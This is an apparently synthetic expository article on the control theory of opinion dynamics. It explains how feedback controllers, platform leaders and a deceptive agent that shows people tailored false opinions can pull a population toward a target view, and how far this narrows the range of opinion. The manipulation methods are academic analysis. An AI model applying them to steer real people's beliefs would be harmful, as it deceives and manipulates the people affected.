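# Steering collective opinion to a target by feedback control, and what it does to diversity

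## Opinions as a system that can be controlled

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views change as they influence one another. Its first mathematical models date from the 1950s, and sociologists, physicists, computer scientists and engineers have added to them since. Control theory, a branch of engineering and mathematics, is the study of how to bring a changing system, such as an aircraft in flight, to a chosen state and keep it there. When control theory is applied to opinions, the system being steered is a social network. A *controller*, which may be a person, a platform or an algorithm, measures people's opinions, compares them with a target, and intervenes to reduce the difference.

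If a controller brings everyone to its chosen opinion, no disagreement remains. It is less clear how much of the disagreement would have disappeared without control, or whether a controller could aim to preserve it. The answers depend heavily on how people influence each other, and therefore on which model of that influence is used.

### Feedback, with three people

A thermostat has all the parts of a control system. The room's temperature is the *state*, the heat from the boiler is the *input*, the number on the dial is the *target*, and the thermometer supplies the *measurement*. *Feedback* means that the measurement determines the input. The boiler fires when the room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. A boiler on a timer has no feedback, because it runs from six to eight whatever the room's temperature.

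For opinions, the state is the list of everyone's views at one moment, each written as a number. For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo's support for a proposal is 0, 0.2 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In each round, all three replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they listen to, including their own. Ana and Cleo each give half their weight to their own opinion and half to Ben's. Ben gives half to his own and a quarter to each of the others. After one round the opinions are 0.1, 0.35 and 0.6, and after two they are 0.225, 0.35 and 0.475, moving closer to 0.35.

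This is the DeGroot model, the simplest of the four in common use. Its rule is

x(t+1) = P x(t),

where x(t) is the list of opinions in round t and P is the table of weights, each row adding up to 1. Miyauchi, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Algorithmic Interventions in Opinion Dynamics*, give the condition for agreement: some power of P must have only positive entries, which roughly means that everyone's influence sooner or later reaches everyone else. The group then settles on the single value π·x(0), where π is the one set of weights that adds up to 1 and satisfies πP = π. In the example π is (¼, ½, ¼), and ¼ × 0 + ½ × 0.2 + ¼ × 1 = 0.35. The plain average of the starting opinions is 0.4. Ben counts double because both of the others listen to him.

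Now suppose a controller wants the group to end at 0.7 and can push only Ben. Each push on Ben raises the final consensus by half the size of the push, so a controller who knows P and the starting opinions can calculate in advance that two pushes of 0.35 will bring the group to 0.7. But if Cleo actually started at 0.6 instead of 1, the same plan leaves everyone at 0.6.

A feedback rule avoids this. In each round, it measures Ben's current opinion and adds half the distance between it and 0.7. The first push is 0.25. After ten rounds the three opinions are about 0.66, 0.67 and 0.66, and after twenty they are all within 0.01 of the target. The rule needs no estimate of Cleo's starting opinion, and the opinions reach 0.7 in either case.

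In this example, DeGroot averaging would have eliminated the disagreement even without the controller, which only determined the opinion the group converged on.

Real controllers also have to weigh results against effort. Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent (2026), in *Speaking of Opinions*, write this as a *cost function*, the quantity that the controller tries to make as small as possible:

J = ∫ [ ½ Σ (xᵢ − x_d)² + (ν/2) Σ uᵢ² ] dt.

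Here x_d is the target and uᵢ is the push on person i. The first sum penalizes each person's distance from the target, the second penalizes the pushing, and the integral adds both up over the whole campaign. The number ν sets how strongly pushing is penalized, so a small ν makes heavy intervention worthwhile.

Measurement is the weak point of the analogy, because a thermometer reads temperature directly, while a platform has to infer opinions from clicks and votes. Xing, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations*, study a hard version of this problem, in which each person gives only a yes or a no in each round, depending on whether a hidden opinion lies above a threshold. They show how to check, up to a small error, whether a model with given starting opinions and degrees of stubbornness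 could have produced the answers, though a model that passes this check may still be wrong.

### Stubbornness, limited hearing and copying

DeGroot's universal agreement is hard to square with any society anyone has lived in. The Friedkin-Johnsen model keeps the averaging but ties each person to an initial view, sᵢ, which never changes:

zᵢ(t) = (1 − αᵢ) sᵢ + αᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ zⱼ(t−1).

The expressed opinion zᵢ is a mixture of the initial view and what person i hears from others, and αᵢ is that person's susceptibility to influence. When every αᵢ is below 1, opinions settle at

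z* = (I − ΛP)⁻¹ (I − Λ) s,

where Λ is the table with the susceptibilities on its diagonal and I is the identity matrix. Give Ana, Ben and Cleo a susceptibility of ½ each and they come to rest at about 0.09, 0.28 and 0.76. They have moved toward each other and then stopped. For a controller this changes the job. The equilibrium depends on s, so a single push on Ben's expressed opinion wears off completely, whereas under DeGroot averaging its effect is permanent. To hold this group somewhere else, the controller must keep pushing or change the initial views themselves.

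Bounded confidence is a different departure from DeGroot. In the version by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, people average only over opinions within a distance ε of their own:

xᵢ(t+1) = the average of all xⱼ(t) with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε.

If all three people are connected to each other and ε = 0.3, Ana and Ben agree on 0.1 after one round, while Cleo hears nobody and stays at 1. With ε = 0.8, Ana and Cleo still start too far apart to hear each other, but both can hear Ben. Averaging with him moves Ana to 0.1 and Cleo to 0.6, which is close enough for them to hear each other. After the second round, all three agree on 0.37.

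Clusters form in larger groups for the same reason. People near the edge of the range have neighbours on one side only, so they move inward and bunch up. Once a gap wider than ε opens between two bunches, it is permanent, because no influence crosses it and averaging within a bunch cannot move anyone outside that bunch's range. *Opinion dynamics*, a review by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), puts the threshold for consensus at about ε = 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 when people have very many connections, and at 0.5 when the number of connections per person stays fixed as the population grows. The shift from clusters to consensus is irregular, since a slightly larger ε can sometimes produce less agreement.

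The voter model replaces the opinion scale with two opinions. At each step, one random person copies a random neighbour. In a finite connected group, this copying eventually leads everyone to the same opinion. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, the probability of a unanimous yes equals the share of people who said yes at the start, so it is one in three for a group of three with one supporter. Under the same condition, the expected share of supporters stays constant, even though every run ends with no diversity. In a fully connected population, the average time to agreement grows in proportion to the number of people.

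### Where a controller can act

In these equations, a controller can act on opinions directly through the term uᵢ, which in practice means advertising or targeted messages. It can also act on links by changing the entries of P, so that people hear more from some acquaintances and less from others.

A controller can also change who takes part by adding *stubborn agents* (or *zealots*), participants who influence others but never change their own opinion. They can reduce diversity or preserve it. In the voter model, zealots who all back one side eventually convert everyone else. But Starnini and colleagues report that when both sides have equal numbers of zealots, even a few are enough to prevent consensus and any lasting majority, however large the population.

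Finally, a controller can decide what people see. Miyauchi and colleagues interpret the weight of a link as the extent of exposure in the feed, so re-ranking a feed and rewiring a network are mathematically almost the same operation. But people may not notice that a friend has slipped to fortieth place in their feed, whereas they would probably notice gaining or losing a friend.

Much of this literature does not use feedback. Most of the algorithms in the survey choose a single intervention in advance, based on its effect on the final equilibrium, although work on multi-stage interventions is growing.

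### What "diversity" and "polarisation" measure

In most of the models, *polarisation* means variance, the average squared distance of opinions from their mean, whereas in everyday speech it means two hostile camps. Starnini and colleagues observe that researchers agree polarisation is lowest when everyone holds the same opinion and highest when half the population sits at each end of the scale. There is no agreed ranking of the cases in between.

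*Opinion diversity*, the range of views people hold, has several measures too. One can count clusters. One can compute the effective number of opinions, 1/Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of people holding opinion k; the sum is the chance that two people picked at random agree. Entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, is similar but gives more weight to rare views. Here are four populations of ten people, on a scale from −1 to 1:

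| Opinions | Variance | Effective number | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people at −1, five at 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Two each at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.61 |
| Two each at −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.125 | 5 | 1.61 |
| All ten at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

From the second row to the third, everyone moves halfway to the middle. This halves the spread of opinions and cuts the variance to a quarter of what it was, so an analyst could truthfully report a 75% drop in polarisation. Variance measures squared spread, so lowering it always means narrowing the range of opinion in that sense. Several published algorithms minimise polarisation defined this way, and on that measure no outcome scores better than the last row.

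Variance also falls from the first row to the second, but here two camps become five groups and the effective number of opinions rises. A report that "polarisation fell" could describe either change.

The same arithmetic applies to the cost function, because the average squared distance from a target always equals the variance plus the squared distance between the mean and the target. With a target of 0.7, the starting opinions of Ana, Ben and Cleo give 0.277 = 0.187 + 0.09. About two thirds of the "error" that the controller is designed to remove is therefore disagreement among the three of them.

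Some authors measure distance from neutrality instead. Miyauchi and colleagues describe a widely used index that averages the squares of the opinions themselves, with 0 as neutral. This index measures how extreme opinions are, so it can be high even when everyone agrees. A population unanimous at 0.9 scores 0.81, while one divided between −0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25.

*Exposure diversity* is the range of views people are shown. It can change without their opinions changing. In experiments on Facebook around the 2020 US election, summarised by Starnini and colleagues, researchers reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded sources and did not find the expected fall in polarised attitudes. A *filter bubble* is a lack of exposure diversity that arises when personalised selection shows someone mainly views they already hold. Having friends who all happen to agree does not by itself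 put a person in a filter bubble, because the term refers to the effect of personalised selection.

*Affective polarisation* is the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Surveys ask people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), so someone who rates their own party 80 and the other 30 has a gap of 50. Two people can hold similar opinions on every issue and still detest each other's parties, so a controller that brought their opinions even closer might not reduce this gap.

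### How the models fare against real people

The evidence for opinion dynamics models is mixed, and the evidence that they can forecast opinion is poor. *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (Moor-Smith and Carpentras, 2026) fitted four models to early rounds of the European Social Survey, then used each to predict the next round from the one before. The test covered six questions on which opinion had moved appreciably, including attitudes to immigration in the United Kingdom and satisfaction with democracy in Finland. No model consistently beat a forecast of no change. Fitting mostly produced settings that switched influence off, which in the Hegselmann-Krause model means a confidence bound near zero.

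The same procedure usually worked well on artificial data generated by the models themselves, except with one model that was too random to reproduce its own results. It is therefore hard to blame the failure on the method alone. Of the four models described above, however, the test included only Hegselmann-Krause. The survey also samples different people each time and doesn't record who influences whom, so the test applies to whole distributions of opinion and doesn't show whether the rules describe individuals.

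There is more evidence at the individual level. *Opinion dynamics* cites experiments in which people mostly kept their opinion and otherwise tended to compromise. Experimental results on bounded confidence conflict. In one experiment, the difference in confidence between two people decided who changed their opinion, and the distance between their opinions did not, while in another, perceived closeness did predict convergence. A version of the voter model with added noise reproduces how vote shares varied across US counties from 1980 to 2012, though matching such a pattern is an easier test than predicting a change. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) repeats a 2017 judgement that only the Friedkin-Johnsen model had gone through a consistent series of experiments on human subjects. That judgement came from Francesco Bullo and Noah Friedkin, who is one of the model's inventors.

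In *D-MODD*, Achitouv, Chavalarias and Fournier-S'niehotta (2026) start from data instead. They used 57 million tweets about climate change from 2022 to infer the positions of nearly 700,000 users, based on whom they retweeted. They found two stable camps, unlike the consensus in DeGroot's model. Users who strayed from their camp tended to drift back, and the midpoint between the camps was unstable. An equation with a systematic pull and a random part closely reproduced the weekly movements. But the equation has no term for one person's effect on another, so a controller cannot use it to predict what would happen if the links changed. A retweet is also at best an indirect sign of a belief.

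Tests of the interventions themselves are even rarer. Miyauchi and colleagues find that researchers mostly try out their algorithms on existing datasets and in simulations, because controlled experiments on a live platform usually require the operating company's cooperation.

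## Feedback that pulls a population to one opinion

The most developed mathematics of steering opinion comes from the physics of gases. *Kinetic theory* describes how many molecules in a gas move at each speed, instead of following each molecule. Since 2014, a group of applied mathematicians around Giacomo Albi and Lorenzo Pareschi has treated large populations the same way, tracking how many people hold each opinion while a controller pulls them toward a target. The target is usually one number, x_d, on a scale from −1 to 1, and full success means that everyone holds it. In the simplest cases, the equations show exactly how much variance in opinion remains after the controller has acted. That variance depends less on how hard the controller pushes than on whether it pushes everyone equally.

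### A push recalculated at every step

Albi, Herty and Pareschi (2014), in *Kinetic description of optimal control problems and applications to opinion consensus*, start from people who influence one another and add a push:

dxᵢ/dt = (1/N) Σⱼ P(xᵢ, xⱼ)(xⱼ − xᵢ) + u.

N is the number of people, and P, between 0 and 1, is how readily person i compromises with person j. For bounded confidence, P is 1 when the two opinions lie within the confidence distance and 0 otherwise. Everyone receives the same push u, as with a broadcast advertisement. The controller chooses u to minimise the same kind of cost function as before, where ν is the penalty on effort.

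Finding the exact minimum means working backwards from the end of the campaign through everyone's opinions, which is hopeless for a large population. The paper therefore uses *model predictive control*, a standard engineering shortcut. The controller divides the campaign into short steps of length Δt, works out the best push for the next step only, applies it, measures again and repeats. The result is usually worse than the true optimum, but it is a feedback law that fits on one line. When influence is mutual, so that P(xᵢ, xⱼ) = P(xⱼ, xᵢ), the push is

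u = Δt (x_d − m) / (ν + Δt²),

where m is the mean opinion. With Δt = 0.1 and ν = 0.01, each push closes half the remaining gap between the mean and the target.

This control can push opinions off the scale of 0 to 1. Ana, Ben and Cleo's opinions average 0.4, so with a target of 0.7 the first push raises everyone by 0.15. Cleo starts at 1 and moves a little toward the others, but she still ends the step at 1.09. Albi and his co-authors rule this out by requiring people to be willing enough to compromise, relative to the strength of the control, that the pull of others keeps them within bounds.

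The paper then derives an equation for a whole population by having people meet in random pairs, like colliding molecules. In each meeting, the two people's opinions move toward each other, and the controller pushes both by the same amount, which now depends on how far the pair's average is from the target. Each opinion also receives a random nudge, or noise, which represents influences the model leaves out, such as what people find out for themselves.

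Switching to pairs changes what the controller can do. A push that is the same for everyone cannot alter the distance between any two people's opinions. Under bounded confidence those distances determine who influences whom, so the population breaks into the same clusters as it would without control, and the controller can only shift the whole population until its mean opinion reaches the target. Pushes that differ from pair to pair can bring clusters together. The simulations use the pair rule. With opinions spread evenly at the start and a confidence distance of 0.2, three main opinions emerged under very weak control (ν = 5000), while under stronger control (ν = 5) the population gathered around the target of 0.

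### From people to a distribution

When the population is very large and each meeting changes opinions only slightly, the pair rule turns into a *Fokker-Planck equation*, which describes how a distribution drifts and spreads:

∂f/∂t = −∂/∂x [(K + H) f] + (σ²/2) ∂²/∂x² (D² f).

Here f(x, t) is the density of people at opinion x, K is the pull of other people, and H is the pull of the controller. The last term is the noise, with strength σ² and a factor D(x) that lets it vary with opinion.

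In the version that Estrada and colleagues present in their review, each person receives an individual push and H is (x_d − x)/κ. This formula can be derived from a controller that looks one step ahead at one person and minimises ½(x + uΔt − x_d)² + ½νu², where ν sets the penalty on effort. Setting the derivative to zero gives u = Δt(x_d − x)/(ν + Δt²). If ν stayed fixed as the steps became shorter, the push would shrink to zero, because acting over so short a step gains almost nothing. Setting ν = κΔt avoids this by shrinking the penalty along with the step, and the push then approaches (x_d − x)/κ. A smaller κ penalises effort less and so gives stronger control.

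The founding paper's own pair rule gives a slightly different push, (4/κ)(x_d − (x + m)/2). A person with opinion x meets partners whose average opinion is m, so the push depends equally on that person's opinion and the population's average.

### How much disagreement is left

Suppose that everyone influences everyone equally (P = 1), that the noise is constant (D = 1), and that the ends of the scale can be ignored. With individual control, a person at x then drifts at the rate

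(m − x) + (x_d − x)/κ.

The pulls between people cancel when averaged over the population, and so does the noise, which leaves dm/dt = (x_d − m)/κ. The mean opinion m therefore moves toward the target x_d, and the gap between them shrinks like e^(−t/κ). With κ = 0.25, about 2% of the gap is left after one unit of time.

For the spread, take each person's distance from the mean. Other people shrink it at rate 1 and the controller shrinks it at rate 1/κ, while noise keeps renewing it. The variance V therefore obeys

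dV/dt = −2(1 + 1/κ)V + σ²,

and settles where the two terms balance, at V = σ² / (2(1 + 1/κ)). Without control it settles at σ²/2. For σ² = 0.04 and κ = 0.25 the figures are 0.004 with control and 0.02 without, so the controller removes four fifths of the variance. The typical distance from the mean (the standard deviation) falls from 0.14 to 0.06.

Most of the population's initial disagreement would disappear without the controller. Opinions spread evenly from −1 to 1 have a variance of 0.333, and people's influence on one another reduces it to 0.02 with no controller present. The controller removes a further 0.016 by suppressing the new disagreement that noise keeps producing. In this model, noise includes whatever people learn on their own. Even after the mean reaches the target, the controller must keep pushing individuals back toward it indefinitely, with a typical push of about 0.25.

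If the controller instead gives everyone the same push, (x_d − m)/κ, the equation for the mean stays the same, so the average reaches the target just as fast. The shared push doesn't change anyone's distance from the mean, so the variance settles at σ²/2 = 0.02, as it would without a controller. Albi and colleagues describe this variant's action as weaker because the push is zero when the population's mean is already on target. It is the better design for moving the average without changing the range of opinion.

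The comparison is clearest if every controller moves the mean at the same speed, here a rate of 4:

| Control | Push on a person at x | Final variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.020 |
| Identical for everyone | 4(x_d − m) | 0.020 |
| By pairs, averaged over partners | 4(x_d − (x + m)/2) | 0.0067 |
| Individual | 4(x_d − x) | 0.004 |

The spread of opinions therefore narrows because the controller tailors its push to each person's distance from the target, which it doesn't need to do to move the average. A controller could even tailor its pushes the opposite way and widen the spread, an approach that belongs with the methods that aim for a whole distribution.

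These calculations describe a model, and they fail in several places, including near the ends of the opinion scale. With a target of 0.95 and individual control, the formula would put about a fifth of the population above 1, the top of the scale. The papers avoid this by making the noise fade toward the extremes, with D = 1 − x². This also changes the shape of the opinion distribution. When such noise is strong, the uncontrolled population settles into two peaks, one on each side of the middle. Albi and his co-authors show that the controller turns them into a single peak at the target.

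The calculation also assumes that only noise keeps people's opinions apart. Suppose instead that, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, each person is also drawn back to an initial view, and that this pull is as strong as the pull toward the mean. Without control, a quarter of the variance of the initial views survives, which is 0.083 if those views are spread evenly from −1 to 1. Individual control with κ = 0.25 leaves one thirty-sixth, or 0.009. The loss is larger where bounded confidence would have preserved separate clusters. Three equal camps at −0.6, 0 and 0.6 have a variance of 0.24, nearly all of which disappears if the controller merges them. Individual control therefore does little harm to diversity in a society that was heading for agreement anyway, but much more where people would have gone on disagreeing. Pushing everyone identically leaves the variance the same as it would be without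 control in all three cases, as long as nobody reaches the end of the scale.

### Steering through leaders

A controller can rarely push everyone. Albi, Pareschi and Zanella (2014), in *Boltzmann type control of opinion consensus through leaders*, let it act only on a small group of leaders, 5% of the population in their simulations. Followers listen to each other and to the leaders. The leaders listen only to each other, but their cost function makes them watch the followers:

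ψ × (distance from the target)² + μ × (distance from the followers' mean)² + effort, with ψ + μ = 1.

The paper calls a leader with a high ψ "radical" and one with a high μ "populistic". If everyone can hear everyone, the two groups' mean opinions obey

dm_F/dt = a(m_L − m_F),
dm_L/dt = b[ψ(x_d − m_L) + μ(m_F − m_L)],

where a is the leaders' pull on followers and b is the strength of the control. For any ψ above zero, the only resting point is the one where both means equal x_d. With ψ = 0 the leaders have no goal of their own, and the two groups simply meet somewhere between their starting points.

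In these equations, staying close to the followers only slows convergence. If a and b are both 1, the slowest part of the gap shrinks at a rate of 1 when ψ = 1, at 0.29 when ψ = 0.5, and at 0.05 when ψ = 0.1. Staying close can help when followers ignore distant leaders. In one simulation, the followers began between −1 and −0.5, the leaders began around their target of 0.5, and followers heard only leaders within a distance of 0.5. A leader who stayed at 0.5 would have had no listeners, since even the nearest follower was 1 away. The leaders first won over a small group, which then drew the majority to the target. When followers could hear leaders at any distance, the leaders still moved away from the target toward the followers and then came back.

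How much disagreement remains among the followers does not depend on how strongly the controller drives the leaders, because κ drops out of the followers' final distribution. With constant noise, their variance is

½ (σ_F² + r σ_L²) / (1 + r),

where r is the weight of contact with leaders relative to contact with other followers, and σ_F² and σ_L² are the noise in each kind of contact. If a conversation with a leader is as noisy as any other, the result is σ_F²/2, the same as with no leaders. If the leaders' message adds no noise and r = 1, the variance halves, from 0.02 to 0.01 in the earlier example. Leaders can therefore shift followers without narrowing their range, but only on the assumption that people come away from the same leader with different impressions. (The control term in the paper's equation for the leaders' full distribution has the wrong sign, and Estrada and colleagues'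 review repeats it. The equations for the means are correct.)

Competing leaders can draw followers together instead of splitting them into camps. In one simulation, two groups of leaders aimed for 0.5 and −0.5, and followers who began spread over the whole scale ended up in the centre. Albi and colleagues compare this to Harold Hotelling's model of two shops on one street, which attract the most customers by moving next to each other. In another simulation, each group of leaders adjusted how much weight it gave to its target and how much to the followers' opinions, depending on how many followers were nearby. The followers at first leaned toward one group, but the other group had ten times as much contact with them and pulled them away.

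### An agent who misstates its opinion

The controller can also be a member of the population. Glendinning, Gomes and Wolfram (2025), in *What is the optimal way to lie?*, study a population of N agents, one of whom has a true opinion x_d that never changes. This agent can show each person a different apparent opinion, and everyone takes what they see as sincere. When everyone hears everyone, lying brings the others to x_d sooner than honesty would, though an honest agent with a fixed opinion would also eventually succeed, since the others drift toward agreement and the only fixed point is x_d.

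If lying carries no penalty, the liar's best strategy is to exaggerate and then tell the truth. The liar shows an opinion of 1 to people below the target x_d and −1 to people above it, then switches abruptly to x_d once they are close enough. In a simulation with 50 agents, everyone reached the target in finite time.

With a penalty on the size of each lie, the liar exaggerates in proportion to the group's distance from the target. Suppose the target is 0 and there are 50 agents, with steps of 0.1 and a penalty of ν = 0.001. If the others already agree on an opinion x, the liar's best reply is roughly −2x, so a group at 0.4 sees −0.8. This apparent opinion is three times as far from the group as the truth would be, so the group moves three times as fast. The time it needs to halve its distance from the target falls from about 35 units to about 12.

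Glendinning and colleagues also try penalties that reflect how liars get caught. When the liar is penalised for telling different people different things, it soon tells everyone the same story. Penalising sudden changes of story makes the liar's apparent opinion swing back and forth around the target before it settles. The most effective restraint is a penalty for changing opinion in ways an ordinary member of the group would not. When this penalty is strong enough, the liar's apparent opinion merges with the group's consensus and stays there, short of the target.

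Another version penalises the absolute size of lies, which favours telling a few large ones. With ten people, the liar deceived two to four at a time. It put little effort into the person with the most extreme starting opinion, 0.99, because the rest of the group would pull that person's opinion toward their own.

Extreme targets take longer to reach, and one reason is that the mean opinion has further to move. Estrada and colleagues report that direct control is less effective for a target such as 0.95, in the sense that convergence takes substantially longer. The underlying numbers come from a hard test in the founding paper, where people's interactions drive them toward the two ends of the scale. The mean started at 0. Under weak control (κ = 10), it was still 0.17 short of a target of 0.25 at time 2, and 0.65 short of a target of 0.95. Both shortfalls are a little under 69% of the original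 distance, so in this test direct control covered about the same share of the distance to each target. With stronger control (κ = 1), the mean was within 0.002 of every target tested.

The liar does slow down near the end of the scale, because exaggerating means showing an opinion beyond the target, and there is little room left there. Suppose the group agrees on x and the liar shows it an opinion of 1. The group then moves at a speed of (1 − x)/N. Moving from −0.5 to 0 takes 0.41N time units, while covering the same distance from 0.4 to 0.9 takes 1.79N, more than four times as long. If the target is exactly 1, the liar can do no better than tell the truth, and the group approaches the target without ever reaching it. Glendinning and colleagues show that the simple formula for the best lie is guaranteed to give an opinion on the scale only if κ is at least (1 + |x_d|)/(1 − |x_d|). This minimum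 is 1 for a target of 0, 3 for 0.5, 19 for 0.9 and infinite for 1. These results assume that how far people give way does not depend on what the liar shows them.

Bounded confidence removes that assumption. A lie outside someone's confidence distance R has no effect, so the liar shows each person an opinion just inside the edge of what that person will listen to and leads them in from there. This is expensive for distant people, who need the largest lies. Glendinning and colleagues prove that consensus at the target is guaranteed if the penalty ν lies below a threshold set by the person furthest away. When steps are short, the threshold is roughly

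(Δt/N) × R d / (d − R)²,

where d is that person's distance from the target. With R = 0.2, a person 0.5 away allows a penalty about 3.6 times as high as a person 1 away. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A simulation at the threshold itself still succeeded, because the most extreme person's neighbours drew that person within the liar's reach. When the penalty was much higher, the liar gave up on distant people and clusters survived. In the large-population simulation with the highest penalty, the clusters on either side of the target were denser than the one at the target.

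When everyone hears everyone, the liar narrows opinion surprisingly little. With constant noise, the variance settles at σ²/(2(1 + s/κ)), where s is the liar's share of all the influence on a person. For s = 0.1, κ = 1 and the usual σ² = 0.04, the variance is 0.018, compared with 0.02 for an honest agent. As with leaders, this result assumes that contact with the liar is as noisy as contact with anyone else.

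Two liars with different goals bring the population to a compromise, again without splitting it into camps. If one has a weight of 0.02 and a goal of 0.5, and the other has a weight of 0.1 and a goal of −0.5, the population settles around −1/3, the weighted average of the goals. Under bounded confidence, two liars who face equal penalties can also bring everyone to the midpoint if their goals are close enough. If one faces a higher penalty, the population can split, and that weaker liar does better than it would alone because the stronger one pulls distant people into the weaker one's range.

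### What the controller must know

The identical push requires knowing only the mean opinion. In a population with a standard deviation of 0.14, a random sample of 1,000 people gives the mean to within about 0.01, so nobody needs to keep a record of any individual's opinion. Individual control requires everyone's opinion at every step. The liar requires this too, along with how each listener's willingness to give way depends on the opinion they are shown. The controllers that narrow opinion most therefore also need the most information about individuals.

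Feedback can compensate for many unknowns, but not for faulty measurements. If every reading is 0.1 too high, the population settles 0.1 below the target even though the readings are on target. Errors that differ from person to person create real differences of opinion. Suppose a platform infers opinions from clicks, with a lasting error for each person that averages zero across the population and has a standard deviation of 0.1. Under individual control with κ = 0.25, each person's opinion is displaced by 1/(1 + κ), or 80%, of their own error. That adds 0.0064 to the variance of 0.004, so more than half of the remaining disagreement would come from the platform's measurement errors.

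A controller that doesn't know how susceptible people are can still bring the mean opinion to the target in some models, but not in others. If people respond to a push only half as much as the controller expects, but nothing draws them back to their initial views, the mean still reaches the target at half the speed. If people are drawn back, the mean stops short. For example, if initial views average 0, the target is 0.5, κ = 0.25 and the pull toward initial views has strength 1, the mean settles at 0.4. A controller that knows this strength can aim for 0.625 and reach 0.5, but if the strength is really 3, the same plan leaves the mean at 0.36. The standard engineering remedy is *integral control*, which adds a push proportional to the accumulated past error. This push keeps growing until the error is gone, so the controller doesn't need to estimate how strongly people are drawn back to their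 initial views.

Planning more than one step ahead requires knowing much more. Albi and Calzola (2025), in *A second order numerical scheme for optimal control of non-linear Fokker–Planck equations*, compute a control for the whole campaign. Their method predicts how the population will change over time, works backwards from the end to find how each push affects the objective, adjusts the pushes and repeats. Düring and Wright (2025), in *PDE-constrained optimal control of a leader-follower opinion formation model*, take the same approach to leaders and followers, and prove that an optimal control exists when its strength is limited. The resulting schedule of pushes for each opinion and moment is optimal only if the model has the correct starting distribution, noise and rule for how people influence one another. These are strong assumptions, because opinion models forecast survey data badly.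 A one-step controller is somewhat less efficient, but it measures the population again before every push.

The kinetic programme has since added people's contacts to what the controller measures. Albi, Calzola and Piu (2025), in *Control of kinetic opinion dynamics in popularity-adaptive social networks*, describe each person by an opinion and a number of followers. Without control, people whose opinions are far from the average tend to lose followers. The feedback law gives extra followers to people who have few, but only if many others hold similar opinions:

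boost = (λ/γ) × R(number of followers) × H(share of people with similar opinions).

λ sets the strength of the boost and γ its cost. R is close to 1 below a chosen number of followers and falls toward 0 above it, while H rises from near 0 to near 1 as the share of like-minded people passes a threshold. Someone with few followers and a rare opinion gets almost no help, so this particular rule favours views that are already common.

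## Steering by changing who hears whom

A controller can also steer opinions by changing only the links between people. Nugent, Gomes and Wolfram (2024), in *Steering opinion dynamics through control of social networks*, worked out when this is enough to bring a whole population to one target. Changing links is a weaker method than pushing on opinions directly, because it can only bring people to a view within the range of opinions they already hold, and it fails if the population splits before reaching the target.

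### Opinions and links that change together

The model has one equation for each person's opinion and one for each link:

dxᵢ/dt = (1/kᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ φ(|xⱼ − xᵢ|)(xⱼ − xᵢ),

dwᵢⱼ/dt = S uᵢⱼ² [(uᵢⱼ + 1)/2 − wᵢⱼ].

The weight wᵢⱼ, between 0 and 1, is how much person i listens to person j. Everyone gives their own opinion a weight of 1, which the controller cannot change, and kᵢ is the sum of all the weights person i gives. The function φ expresses bounded confidence.

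The controller sets uᵢⱼ to a value between −1 and 1. A setting of 1 moves the link's weight toward 1, a setting of −1 moves it toward 0, and a setting of 0 leaves it unchanged. S limits how fast the controller can change the weight. At a setting of −1, a link loses 63% of its weight in time 1/S, so no link disappears immediately.

The cost function again adds effort to distance from the target:

J = ∫ [α Σ uᵢⱼ² + β Σ (xᵢ − x_d)²] dt.

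The best setting for each link turns out to be 1, −1 or 0, and never anything in between. To see why, let q be the amount by which a slightly stronger link would reduce future costs. The net benefit of a setting u is then

u² × {qS[(u + 1)/2 − w] − α}.

If q is positive, both u² and the expression in braces grow as u rises from 0 to 1, so if a half-strength setting is worth the effort, full strength is better. The same reasoning gives u = −1 when q is negative. If no setting is worth the effort, the controller leaves the link alone. This result depends on effort and speed both growing with u², and other assumptions could favour intermediate settings.

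### Two ways to lose the target

Adding Dan and Eve to the earlier group of three shows what can go wrong. The five opinions are 0 (Ana), 0.2 (Ben), 0.45 (Dan), 0.7 (Eve) and 1 (Cleo). People hear only opinions within 0.35 of their own, and the target is 0.8.

Listening moves people toward opinions that others already hold, so the lowest opinion in the group can only rise and the highest can only fall. Nugent and colleagues conclude that the group can agree on the target only if the target stays between the lowest and highest opinions at all times (the *range condition*). Here only Cleo is above the target of 0.8. Suppose Cleo listens to Eve with a weight of 1 and there are no other links. If the controller does nothing, Cleo falls below 0.8 after 2.2 units of time, after which no arrangement of links can bring anyone back up to it. If the controller weakens the link at full speed, Cleo stops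 at 0.7 + 0.3 × 2^(−1/S), which is 0.85 when S = 1 but 0.775, below the target, when S = 0.5.

The *gap condition* is that neighbouring opinions must stay within the confidence distance of each other. Suppose the only link is from Eve to Dan, meaning that Eve listens to Dan. Without control, Eve's opinion drops below 0.65 after 0.45 units of time. Cleo is then permanently beyond everyone's confidence distance, because nobody in the lower group can rise above Eve. Weakening Eve's link to Dan prevents this only if S is above 3.1. If the controller also strengthens a link from Eve to Cleo, S = 1 is enough, and Eve's opinion falls no lower than 0.67.

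### Gathering the population

Nugent and colleagues prove that a fast enough controller can succeed if both conditions hold at the start and the target is not exactly at either end of the range. Their proof builds the control explicitly and is easiest to follow when there are no links at first.

The controller begins with the people furthest from the target. Ana listens to Ben until Ana is close enough to hear Dan directly. Ben starts listening to Dan only after that, so Ben's move cannot leave Ana behind. Once Ana and Ben are both close enough to hear Eve, Dan starts listening to Eve. Meanwhile, Eve listens to nobody and stays at 0.7, so the other three gather just below 0.7 while Cleo waits at 1.

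Now Eve and Cleo, the nearest people on either side of the target, listen to each other. If Cleo gives Eve's opinion as much weight as her own, and Eve gives Cleo's a third as much weight as her own, they meet at 0.8 and the others follow. In the model these weights have to build up from zero, so the controller adjusts the meeting point by choosing when to stop increasing each one. Nugent and colleagues found suitable stopping times by simulating many pairs.

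If people already have links, the controller first has to fade out the unwanted ones before they carry anyone across the target or open a gap. The proof guarantees success when

S > D × max{d₁, d₂, 4(N − 1)/R}.

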